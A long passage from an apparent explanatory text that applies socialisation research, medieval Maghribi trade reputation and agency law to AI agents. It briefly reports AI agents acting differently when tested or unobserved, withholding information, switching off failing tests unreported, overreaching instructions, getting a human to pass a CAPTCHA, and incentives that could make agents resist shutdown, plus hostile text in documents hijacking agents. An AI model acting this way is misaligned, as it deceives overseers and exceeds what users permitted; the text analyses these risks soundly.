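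In *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007) combined results from 70 samples of newcomers. They tested whether an employer's tactics and the newcomer's own search for information affect performance and turnover through three kinds of adjustment: understanding the role, feeling able to do it, and being accepted by colleagues. The results generally supported this model. Most such research is correlational, though, and employers who train recruits well may also keep them for other reasons, such as better pay.

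Only part of this applies to AI agents. Clear instructions can help an AI agent understand its role, and a company can easily give every copy the same instructions in the same order. More confidence doesn't help an AI agent that already states its mistakes confidently. Acceptance matters to people partly because colleagues explain things to people they like and trust, often in informal conversations that AI agents miss.

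### An AI agent on its first day

A new AI agent has far more general knowledge of programming, law or accounting than most recruits. But it knows nothing about the company's history, and it can't watch an experienced colleague for a month. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* adds that AI agents normally lack dependable memories of past work. Some products now store notes between sessions, but the agent still has to save the right things and find them again.

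In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR listed several likely reasons, including that the AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge of the projects.

That trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and new participants took an estimated 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

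METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

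The follow-up does little to show how much local knowledge matters. If a lack of local knowledge were the main obstacle, one might expect AI to help more in younger projects, which have less history to know. The new participants' projects included more young ones, yet their estimated speedup was smaller. Both estimates are too uncertain to draw much from the difference.

### Giving a coding agent written local knowledge

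Programmers try to supply local knowledge through instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. A typical file describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

There is little evidence that these files make agents more successful. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by an AI agent lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. The generated files also increased costs by 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

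The agents did act on the files. They used one programming tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without an instruction file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. Giving the agents reference pages to consult did not help either, even though in two projects these were many times longer than the instruction file. Khatri examined attempts that had nearly succeeded and found engineering mistakes. In one, the agent's code should have renewed a login before it expired, but instead tried again after a failure. Knowing more about the project would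 not have prevented this.

However, Khatri's study had only 17 tasks, so it had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement. The tests in both studies measured whether the code worked, not whether a colleague would have thought it fit the rest of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues also had an AI agent write a detailed description of each task based on the real solution. These descriptions may have supplied some of the knowledge that a user would normally forget to mention.

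Local knowledge can still save time. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that a colleague would give a new employee: the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, although this result rests on five tasks. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, found a more general saving. Across 124 small changes, Codex's median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds with a file. They did not test whether the changes were correct.

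### When the file is out of date

Written knowledge can also become wrong. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed different conventions from those the existing code consistently followed. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

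A recruit who saw every colleague ignoring the manual would probably ask which to follow. Xu and Wu think the agents defer to the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as information returned by a tool. Providers train models to give tool results less authority than instructions, so that hostile text in a document can't take control of the agent. This also stops the agent from learning from practice, which was how the laser builders learned most.

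Adding one sentence to the user's instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%. Xu and Wu made every file wrong on purpose, so their experiment does not show how often this problem occurs, but they cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of such files had never changed since they were first saved. The added sentence gives the wrong result when a team has just adopted a new convention and its file is correct, but it has not yet updated its old code.

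### Reading everything a company has written

A strong objection to all this is that a recruit reads a few manuals and asks colleagues about the rest, whereas a company can let an AI agent search every document, message and past change it has kept. The agent can therefore start with more information than any recruit. The studies of instruction files don't show how much this would help, because Gloaguen and colleagues removed the record of past changes from the projects in their new benchmark, and Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's automatic memory.

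The laser case suggests what such access could recover:

| Kind of knowledge | In the laser laboratories | At a company | Would reading everything help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to one group but not another | Banister rail works as an electrode | Another team has already fixed the same fault | Yes, if somebody recorded it |
| Too obvious to mention | The capacitor's lead has to be short | A customer's warehouse closes early on Fridays | Often, because delivery records may reveal it |
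| Deliberately kept back | Details that visitors did not ask about | A manager's private doubts about a supplier | Rarely |
| Not yet recognised as important | The property of the transformer | The reason one machine keeps failing | Only if somebody happened to record the right detail |
| Judgement without a complete rule | Fitting the parts together so that the laser runs | How blunt to be with a particular customer | Partly, because the agent can imitate past examples |

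The gain in the first row could be large. The British laboratories often did not know that others were working on the same problem, and some teams in large companies don't either. An agent that could read all the laboratories' notes might have found the banister rail in minutes.

An agent with access to a record may not use it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that received no reminder opened an available policy file in 12 of 347 runs. An agent has to suspect that a rule exists before it looks for one, just as visitors to the laser laboratories had to know what to ask.

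Records also show what people did more reliably than why they did it. Suppose an AI agent finds that for five years a company has never invoiced a certain customer on a Friday. The customer may have asked for this, or the employee who wrote the invoices may not have worked on Fridays. The agent can copy the pattern without knowing which explanation is right, but if the reason was the employee's schedule and that employee has since left, there is no reason to continue it. If nobody recorded the reason, the agent has to ask someone who was there.

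Unwritten norms are harder still to learn. An agent can learn from thousands of old emails how a company usually addresses its customers, and may imitate the tone better than a recruit would. But the emails don't include the message that an experienced employee decided not to send, or the phone call they made instead. They also reflect some norms that the company has since dropped. Even Shattuck's officers, who shared years of training, often made decisions that did not match their commander's intent.

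A company can collect some of this knowledge as the laser builders did, by trying, failing and going back to someone who knows. The agent does a real but reversible task, and a person experienced in that work corrects it. Each correction shows something that nobody had thought to write down. The person can add it to the instructions with the reason and the date, so others can later tell whether it still applies. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out anything the agent can find for itself. If software can check a rule, the company should not rely on the instruction file alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites another experiment, in which turning the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%.

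### Who will know the job later

This method depends on having someone who knows the work well enough to correct it. People usually gain that knowledge by doing the work themselves, starting with the simpler parts, which are often what a company would first give to an AI agent. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* points out that delegating to employees also develops them for more demanding roles. Replacing them with AI agents may save money now, but the company may lose expertise, future managers and informal knowledge that it will need later.

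Suppose an AI agent saves a company $5,000 a year by taking over work that a junior employee would have learned from. After five years the company needs an expert, and hiring one from outside costs $30,000 more than promoting the junior would have. Ignoring interest, the company has saved $25,000 and lost $30,000. If there was an even chance that the junior would have left before then, the expected loss is $15,000, and the AI agent was the better choice. But each company that reasons this way is counting on others to train the experts it plans to hire, and they may be reasoning the same way.

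## The Maghribi traders: reputation and repeated dealing as safeguards

In the eleventh century, rumours spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jewish merchant in Jerusalem, had embezzled another merchant's money. Abūn complained to a former business associate that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been" and accused the associate of being ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

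The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain. Historians know them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save a great deal by having another trader sell his goods in Palermo. But the merchant could not see the sale, so the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

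*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Avner Greif, 1989) argues that the traders kept their agents honest by forming a "coalition". They hired agents from their own group, exchanged news about them and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why it could be in a merchant's own interest to refuse to hire an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. Each merchant therefore does better to hire someone with a clean record. In Greif's model, no agent is by nature more inclined to cheat than another, so a past offence matters only because merchants expect one another not to hire the offender.

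One trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, seems to have had this in mind. He sold a merchant's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He had no legal duty to share the gain and planned to do less business with the merchant, but he shared it anyway.

### Reputation or the courts

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) argued that the traders relied mainly on the law. Maghribi merchants registered partnerships as legal deeds, had courts certify their correspondence and took disputes to Jewish and Muslim judges. The Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also had Muslim partners, whom a Maghribi coalition could not have disciplined.

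Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disputed the accusations against them, and a merchant might invent one to get compensation. Khallūf told the owner of the pepper that he would never have become the man's partner if he had listened to what people said.

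Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He was asking whether courts could keep a distant agent honest. By his count, the studies that Edwards and Ogilvie cited mentioned only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. They gave examples of between six and ten Muslim partners and agents, compared with at least 550 Maghribis in the same documents. They thought someone had accused Abūn in a court of law, but the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered.

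Greif and his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, have moved closer together. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif traces how their position changed. In 2008 they called the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts, in 2009 they placed it alongside reputation, and by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to rank the two. In the version they published in 2012, they still rejected the coalition but accepted that some traders had formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. The historian Jessica Goldberg's book on these merchants describes how they used both gossip and the law to manage their agents.

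We can't tell how much the law mattered by counting lawsuits, because the threat of a lawsuit may keep an agent honest even if no one goes to court. The letters show that a trader with a bad reputation could lose business with people he had never cheated, but not that reputation would have been enough in a place without courts.

### Working hard to look able

Reputation can also make people work harder even when nobody suspects them of cheating. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, people work hard because employers use the results to judge their ability and base future pay on that judgement.

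Suppose a consultant's output depends on ability, effort and luck, and clients see only the total. If ability and luck vary equally, an extra $100 of output in the first year raises the clients' estimate of the consultant's ability, and so the next year's pay, by $50. In the tenth year, the same $100 raises it by only about $9, because the clients already have nine years of results. Clients expect newcomers to work hard and allow for this when judging their ability, so a newcomer who took it easy would look less able than they were.

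An AI agent has no future pay to raise, but its provider has something closer to a career, because customers judge the provider's next model partly by its last one. This gives a new provider a particularly strong reason to impress customers, but only in ways they can see. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that benchmark scores already serve as a kind of certificate for AI models, although they are often only weakly connected to performance in real work. A provider can therefore gain a good reputation by improving its scores in ways that do little for users.

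### When cheating does not pay

A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value future dealings. In 1963 Stewart Macaulay described how Wisconsin businesses often settled disputes without using the law, even though they could have sued. Lawsuits are expensive, and a court may be unable to verify what both parties know. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy later analysed such agreements mathematically.

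Suppose an agent can gain g once by cheating, while continuing to deal honestly is worth v to the agent in each future period. If the agent cheats, the principal never deals with them again. The discount factor δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. It is below 1 because people prefer to have money sooner and because the relationship might end anyway. By cheating, the agent loses

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δ/(1 − δ) × v,

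so cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × v.

If the gain is 10 and the value per period is 2, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 5, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 83%.

A boycott makes this condition easier to meet. Suppose the agent works for five merchants, and each relationship is worth 2 a year. If only the cheated merchant leaves, δ still has to be at least 5/6. If all five leave, the agent loses 10 a year, and a δ of 1/2 is enough. If the other four hear the news a year late, the threshold rises to about 0.60, provided the agent doesn't use that year to cheat them too. Slow letters would therefore have weakened Greif's coalition, but it would still have deterred some cheating.

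The threat of lost business does not deter cheating if both sides know when the relationship will end. In the last period the agent has no future business to lose, so it gains by cheating. The principal foresees this and refuses to deal in that period, so the agent has no future business to lose in the period before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

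This safeguard is also weaker when agents can easily take on new identities. If an agent can start again under another name at a cost of 3, cheating still brings a net gain of 7. Abūn could not easily have done this, because Maghribis recognised one another by their names, birthplaces and relatives. While trying to defend his standing, he added his birth city to his signature.

Finally, an agent loses nothing if nobody notices the cheating. If the principal discovers only half of all cheating, the agent's expected loss is half as large, and δ in the first example has to be at least 10/11, or about 91%.

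These weaknesses affect an AI agent much more than its provider:

| | The AI agent | Its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Known end date | An instance (one running copy) that ends with its task has no future to lose | It hopes to sell for years, unless it is near bankruptcy or leaving the market |
| Cheap new identity | Anyone with access to the model can start another copy under a new name | A new brand is expensive, but the provider can put a different model behind an old name |
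| Unobserved conduct | The user sees few of its steps | Users can't easily tell which model it ran |

Unobserved conduct is the most serious of these for a provider. Suppose a provider could save $3 million by secretly running a cheaper model for a while, and that its customers' trust is worth $500,000 in profit each month. With a monthly δ of 0.95, losing that trust would cost 19 × $500,000 = $9.5 million. The substitution is profitable if the chance of discovery is below about 32%.

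Customers can raise that chance by comparing results and publishing them. The Maghribis did something similar in their letters. Greif estimates that about 15% of the content concerned other traders' behaviour.

### Giving an AI agent or its operator something to lose

Some researchers want to make AI agents easier to identify so that each agent can build a track record. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's usual behaviour, a cryptographic key and a link to the person responsible for the agent. They assume that anyone can copy a model at almost no cost. They also worry that an operator could earn a good reputation with one model and then secretly replace it.

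The behavioural profile could expose such a swap, although a replacement that behaves normally most of the time might go undetected. The link to a person deals more directly with the ease of creating new identities, because an operator who can create a thousand new agents cannot as easily take on a new identity themselves.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* instead proposes motivating the AI agent itself through a continuing identity. The principal would keep a record of the agent's verified results and give a reliable agent more computing power and authority over time. A reset would erase the standing the agent had earned. The paper derives a minimum δ for this arrangement and argues that designers can raise an agent's δ by preserving its memory and accounts. Its formula assumes that slacking always ends the relationship and hard work always preserves it, although an agent that works hard can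 still fail.

There is little evidence that continuity helps. In the paper's simulation, which assumes that agents respond to incentives, removing the rewards for long service reduced the value obtained per unit of cost by only 0.1%. The paper's explanation is that the other incentives were already strong enough.

The paper also warns that an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist being shut down. It recommends giving new agents little authority and making resets easy. But the incentive works only if the agent loses something in a reset, so a stronger incentive also gives the agent more reason to resist one. Whether AI agents value their future at all is still unsettled, as discussed in the office shop case.

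A bond avoids this problem because the operator deposits the money and forfeits it if a check finds misconduct. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, by the blogger sphelps, describes blockchain services that require such deposits and suggests adding public performance records and independent checks. If cheating gains the operator 10 and the chance of discovery is one half, a bond of at least 20 removes the expected gain, even if the two sides never deal again.

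The Maghribis had something like a bond. Greif found that 71% of those who appear repeatedly in the documents worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. A Maghribi agent therefore often had money or goods of his own in other traders' hands. When a merchant accused a Tunisian trader named Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. (Edwards and Ogilvie dispute that the sale was the reason.)

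Bonds share a weakness with the Maghribi system, because both need someone to decide whether an accusation is true. Automatic checks can settle simple cases, such as whether a program passes its tests. For work that is hard to judge, they may punish honest mistakes or miss careful cheating.

Insurance would also compensate the user. An insurer that must pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to inspect the agent and to charge careless operators more. But a fully insured operator may take less care, which is moral hazard again. Legal liability, the subject of the next case, can also make someone other than the user pay.

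The simplest approach is to rely on the provider's existing reputation. Concern for reputation discourages misconduct that would cause a scandal, but it does less to prevent small losses that each user bears alone. Reputation is also a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job, because a provider famous for its programming tools can still sell an agent that handles invoices badly.

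### Offering a model a bonus

The proposal to motivate AI agents directly depends on whether they respond to incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. In half of the 240 runs, the instructions added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly:

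| | Ordinary instructions | With the bonus message |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, one attempt | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Larger model for valuable tasks, checking and a second attempt if the first fails | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model had two fewer successes out of 60 with the message than without it, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Most of the tasks were too easy to leave room for improvement. Only the 15 scheduling tasks were reasonably hard, and on those the success rate was 60% without the message and 53% with it. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a moderate effect, and no real bonus was at stake.

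The additional resources raised success to 100%, at about 4.8 times the cost under ordinary instructions. The paper counts them as a genuine incentive because they change what the agent can do. But a larger model and a second attempt would also help an agent indifferent to rewards, so this result does not show that the models were motivated.

Models may respond to who is watching, however. In older experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, sphelps and Rebecca Ranson had the models play a sales assistant who represented Shell Oil while helping a customer who preferred an electric car. The assistant chose a petrol SUV when only Shell would see its explanation, and was more likely to choose the electric car when the customer would see it. The experiments gave the assistant conflicting loyalties, so the result does not show that it was seeking a reward. It does suggest that an agent with nothing to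 gain may still act differently when the user can't see its reasons.

Rewards during training do change an AI model itself, but a bonus offered in the instructions only adds text to its input.

### A record without a career

In Greif's model, merchants deter cheating by threatening not to hire agents with a record of it. An AI agent's record is more useful for predicting its behavior, and it can allow better predictions than any employer can make about a person.

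A company that asks about a new supplier's past work might learn of 20 jobs. Even if all 20 went well, the supplier's true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Before giving an AI agent a real job, the company could test it on 1,000 of the company's past jobs. If the agent failed 20, its true failure rate on such jobs would probably be between 1% and 3%. The result would also apply to every copy with the same model, instructions and tools. The labour-market model of Zhang and colleagues includes this advantage, since an AI agent can do many jobs at once and each one adds to its record.

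The record loses much of its value when the provider changes the model. A Maghribi trader's name, birthplace and relatives identified him, but an AI agent can keep its name when the model behind it changes. The company should therefore store the model version with its test results and, as the Fremont case suggested, treat a new version like a new supplier.

The record can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. To check for this, the company can review a random sample of the agent's real work. If the agent failed 2% of the tests but 6% of 500 real jobs, either the tests were too easy or the agent treated them differently. Either way, the company should trust the results from the real work.

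An agent that completes 1,000 jobs without a failure could still fail about once in 330 jobs, so an agent with a good record still needs the limits on rare but ruinous actions described in the Punjab case.

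## Air Canada's chatbot: authority, instructions and liability in agency law

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which stated that passengers could not apply for the reduced fare after travelling.

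Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the full price, C$1,640.36 in total, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. There, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The damages seem to be $20 too low, because two of the additions in the decision are each off by $10.)

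Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and the airline responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the linked page gave the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

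The legal basis for the decision was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. None of this depends on whether the chatbot was Air Canada's agent or what authority it had, so the decision is not a ruling on agency law.

The decision is also a modest precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.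 Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates.

Besides giving wrong information, an AI agent can place an order, accept a price or cancel a booking in someone else's name. Agency law has long had rules for people who do these things.

### Acting in someone else's name

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the main summary of the American rules on agency. US courts often rely on it, though it is not a statute and does not apply in British Columbia. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control.

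This definition is narrower than the economists'. DeMott (2007) notes in *Disloyal Agents* that economists count garage mechanics and architects as agents, while the common law does not. A legal agent has the power to create rights and obligations for the principal. An assistant who hires a van in the company's name has this power, unlike the mechanics who missed Schneider's loose battery cable.

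Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others but stops them from escaping the consequences of their choices by doing so. Under the Restatement, for example, an employer is liable for torts (wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. Air Canada's argument would therefore have been weak in the United States even if an employee had given Moffatt the wrong information.

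An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, for reasons explained below. Legal scholars who apply these rules to AI agents mostly do so by analogy.

### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to take an action if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes the principal wants it, based on what the principal has said or done. This authority extends to steps the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for overnight delivery, although other services charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do so, because the employer stressed the urgency and said nothing about cost. An AI agent with the same instruction could reasonably make the same choice.

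An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's power can therefore be wider than the principal intended.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office supplies and tells it to spend no more than $1,000 per order. The company opened the agent's account with a supplier and has always paid the bills, including one for $1,500. The supplier doesn't know about the limit. If the buyer were a human employee, the rules would probably apply like this:

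| Order | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| $600 of paper | Yes | Yes |
| $1,400 of paper | No, because it exceeds the limit | Probably, because the company has paid for a larger order |
| A $30,000 van | No | Probably not, because nothing the company did suggests that the buyer may order vans |
| $600 of paper, after the company has told the buyer to stop but before it has told the supplier | No | Probably |

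Either kind of authority binds the company to the order. A human employee who ignored the limit would have breached a duty to the company, which could discipline the employee or try to recover its loss. An AI agent has no assets to pay for the loss, and its provider may not have agreed to cover such losses. The company therefore has more reason to prevent the order, by telling the supplier about the limit or having the account reject any order above $1,000.

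Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that agents are able to use their power for more purposes than they are allowed to. For example, an employee with a company card can overspend but is not allowed to. With an AI agent, the company can often remove the ability as well as the permission.

An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming it. When Claudius tried to hire a security officer for the office shop, its offer alone would not have committed Anthropic. Apparent authority would have depended on whether the company had done something that made the offer believable. A stranger might have had a better case than an employee who knew the shop was an experiment.

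Some businesses honour what their AI tools tell customers without waiting for a legal ruling. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI customer service tools quoted wrong prices. The chief executive honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further mistakes.

Actual authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. An AI agent that is still ordering food for a cancelled conference no longer has authority to do so, even if nobody has withdrawn the instruction. It can recognise this only if it knows what the food was for. Commanders tell officers their intent for the same reason.

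### Reading an instruction reasonably

The Restatement requires agents to infer reasonably what the principal wants from the principal's words, conduct and situation and, in some circumstances, to ask for clarification. Kolt applies this to a challenge proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI agent must make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the permitted ways of advertising, so the agent has to decide all of this. Some of the most profitable options may be ones the user would never have approved.

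AI agents can misinterpret much simpler instructions too. Desai and Riedl cite an example from researchers at OpenAI: a user asks an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a ticket to Japan. The flight might help someone get the ingredients, but no reasonable assistant would think the user had asked for it.

The more freedom the principal gives, the wider the agent's implied authority. The agent's reasonable actions still bind the principal, even if the principal later regrets having been so vague. This is another drawback of giving an AI agent a short specification. A user who asks it to "find us a good venue" will find it harder to complain that it chose an expensive one.

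The test is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the agent believes. Kolt points out that saying what an AI agent believes or knows is difficult and controversial. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid this problem by holding the people behind the software to objective standards and treating AI programs as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

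Desai and Riedl object that talking about software's intentions encourages people to treat it as human, but they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin are mainly asking which people should be responsible. An objective standard may be enough for interpreting instructions. A court could ask whether a reasonable assistant would have bought the plane ticket, without finding out what the model believed.

### Which instructions to obey

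Agents must obey all lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. Both conditions matter for AI agents.

The first excludes unlawful instructions. A human bookkeeper would have no duty to obey a manager who asked for last month's date on an invoice to evade tax, and an AI agent shouldn't obey either. Some researchers want AI agents to be designed to follow the law. Kolt quotes Gervais and Nay, who hope that a deeper understanding of law could guide AI agents in the vast majority of everyday situations, but accept that it will never resolve highly ambiguous cases that need a court. The onion contract in the office shop suggests a more ordinary difficulty, which is that an agent may not think of the law in time.

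The other condition is that the instruction must come from the principal or someone the principal has designated. An AI agent that reads email may find a message telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger. The sender is neither, so the agent should treat the message as information about what someone wants. Claudius's customers likewise could ask for a discount but had no right to order one.

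### Loyalty instead of a list of prohibitions

An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The Restatement sets out several more specific duties, which suggest what disloyalty might look like with an AI agent:

| A human agent must not | Possible equivalent with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Accept a benefit from an outsider for work done for the principal | A shopping agent favours shops that pay its provider a commission |
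| Deal with the principal on behalf of the other side | Agents from one provider negotiate for both buyer and seller, and the provider tunes them to favour the seller |
| Compete with the principal or help its competitors | An agent helps a retailer choose products, and its provider uses the results to sell the same products |
| Use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes | A provider trains its next model on a client's contracts without permission |

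A principal can consent to such conduct, but only after the agent discloses the material facts. The consent must cover a specific act or a type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause in a provider's terms allowing any use of a customer's data would be hard to reconcile with this standard.

The duty of loyalty reduces how much a principal has to spell out. According to a comment on section 8.01 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, the duty makes it "unnecessary for the principal to graft explicit qualifications and prohibitions" onto the agent's authority. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find a caterer for a $5,000 event. Without a duty of loyalty, the manager would have to forbid the assistant to take a commission, reveal the budget to bidders, hire a relative's company at an inflated price or order food for a private party on the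 company's account. If each such list took six minutes to write, a manager who delegated 200 jobs a year would spend 20 hours writing prohibitions and still forget some.

An assistant who fulfills the duty of loyalty may still choose a bad caterer or misunderstand the date. Agents also have a duty of care, which requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from those with special skills. But neither duty gives the agent information that the principal forgot to provide.

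A principal can rely on a human agent's loyalty partly because the law may make a disloyal agent hand over the profits and pay punitive damages. An AI agent faces no such consequences. In every example in the table, the provider gains, and it is not obvious that a company selling software is legally the user's agent. A user can therefore leave out the prohibitions only if training has made the AI agent behave as a loyal agent would. Kolt writes that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

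Training had apparently not achieved this for Claudius, if Anthropic is right about why it gave discounts. Until there is better evidence, users should write down the few prohibitions that matter most, such as not revealing the budget to bidders, and test whether the AI agent also follows unwritten ones.

### Keeping the principal informed

An agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts that matter to the agent's duties or that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. In a dispute, the agent has to show that it disclosed enough. The agent must also admit when it has broken an obligation to the principal.

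A coding agent should tell the user if it switched off a test because it could not get the program to pass. A travel-booking agent that books a cheaper room should mention that the hotel has stopped offering refunds. Otherwise, the user will see a finished task and have no reason to look further.

Kolt considers this duty highly relevant to AI agents but hard to apply. Researchers do not yet know how to establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately, and in some studies AI systems have strategically withheld information. A user can easily ask an agent to list its failed attempts, but for these reasons the list may be incomplete.

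Kolt acknowledges that AI agents have one advantage over people here. Software can automatically record everything an AI agent does, while nobody has a complete record of an employee's day. This makes the duty to keep accounts easier to reproduce than the duty to volunteer important information. A log of 3,000 actions may include the switched-off test, but someone still has to notice it.

### Passing the work on

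An agent needs authority from the principal to appoint a subagent, someone who does part of the agent's work. Kolt explains that an agent may typically appoint one either when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal agrees, or when the agent must protect the principal's interests in an emergency and cannot reach the principal.

Suppose a law firm gives an AI agent a confidential contract to summarise, and the agent sends parts of it to another company's translation agent. The firm's consent to one provider seeing the contract does not extend to a second. There is also no emergency, since the AI agent could have messaged the firm and waited for a reply.

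AI agents can also pass work to people. Kolt cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which researchers used the model to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. A user who forbids an AI agent to access a site might not think to forbid it to ask a person to get past the puzzle.

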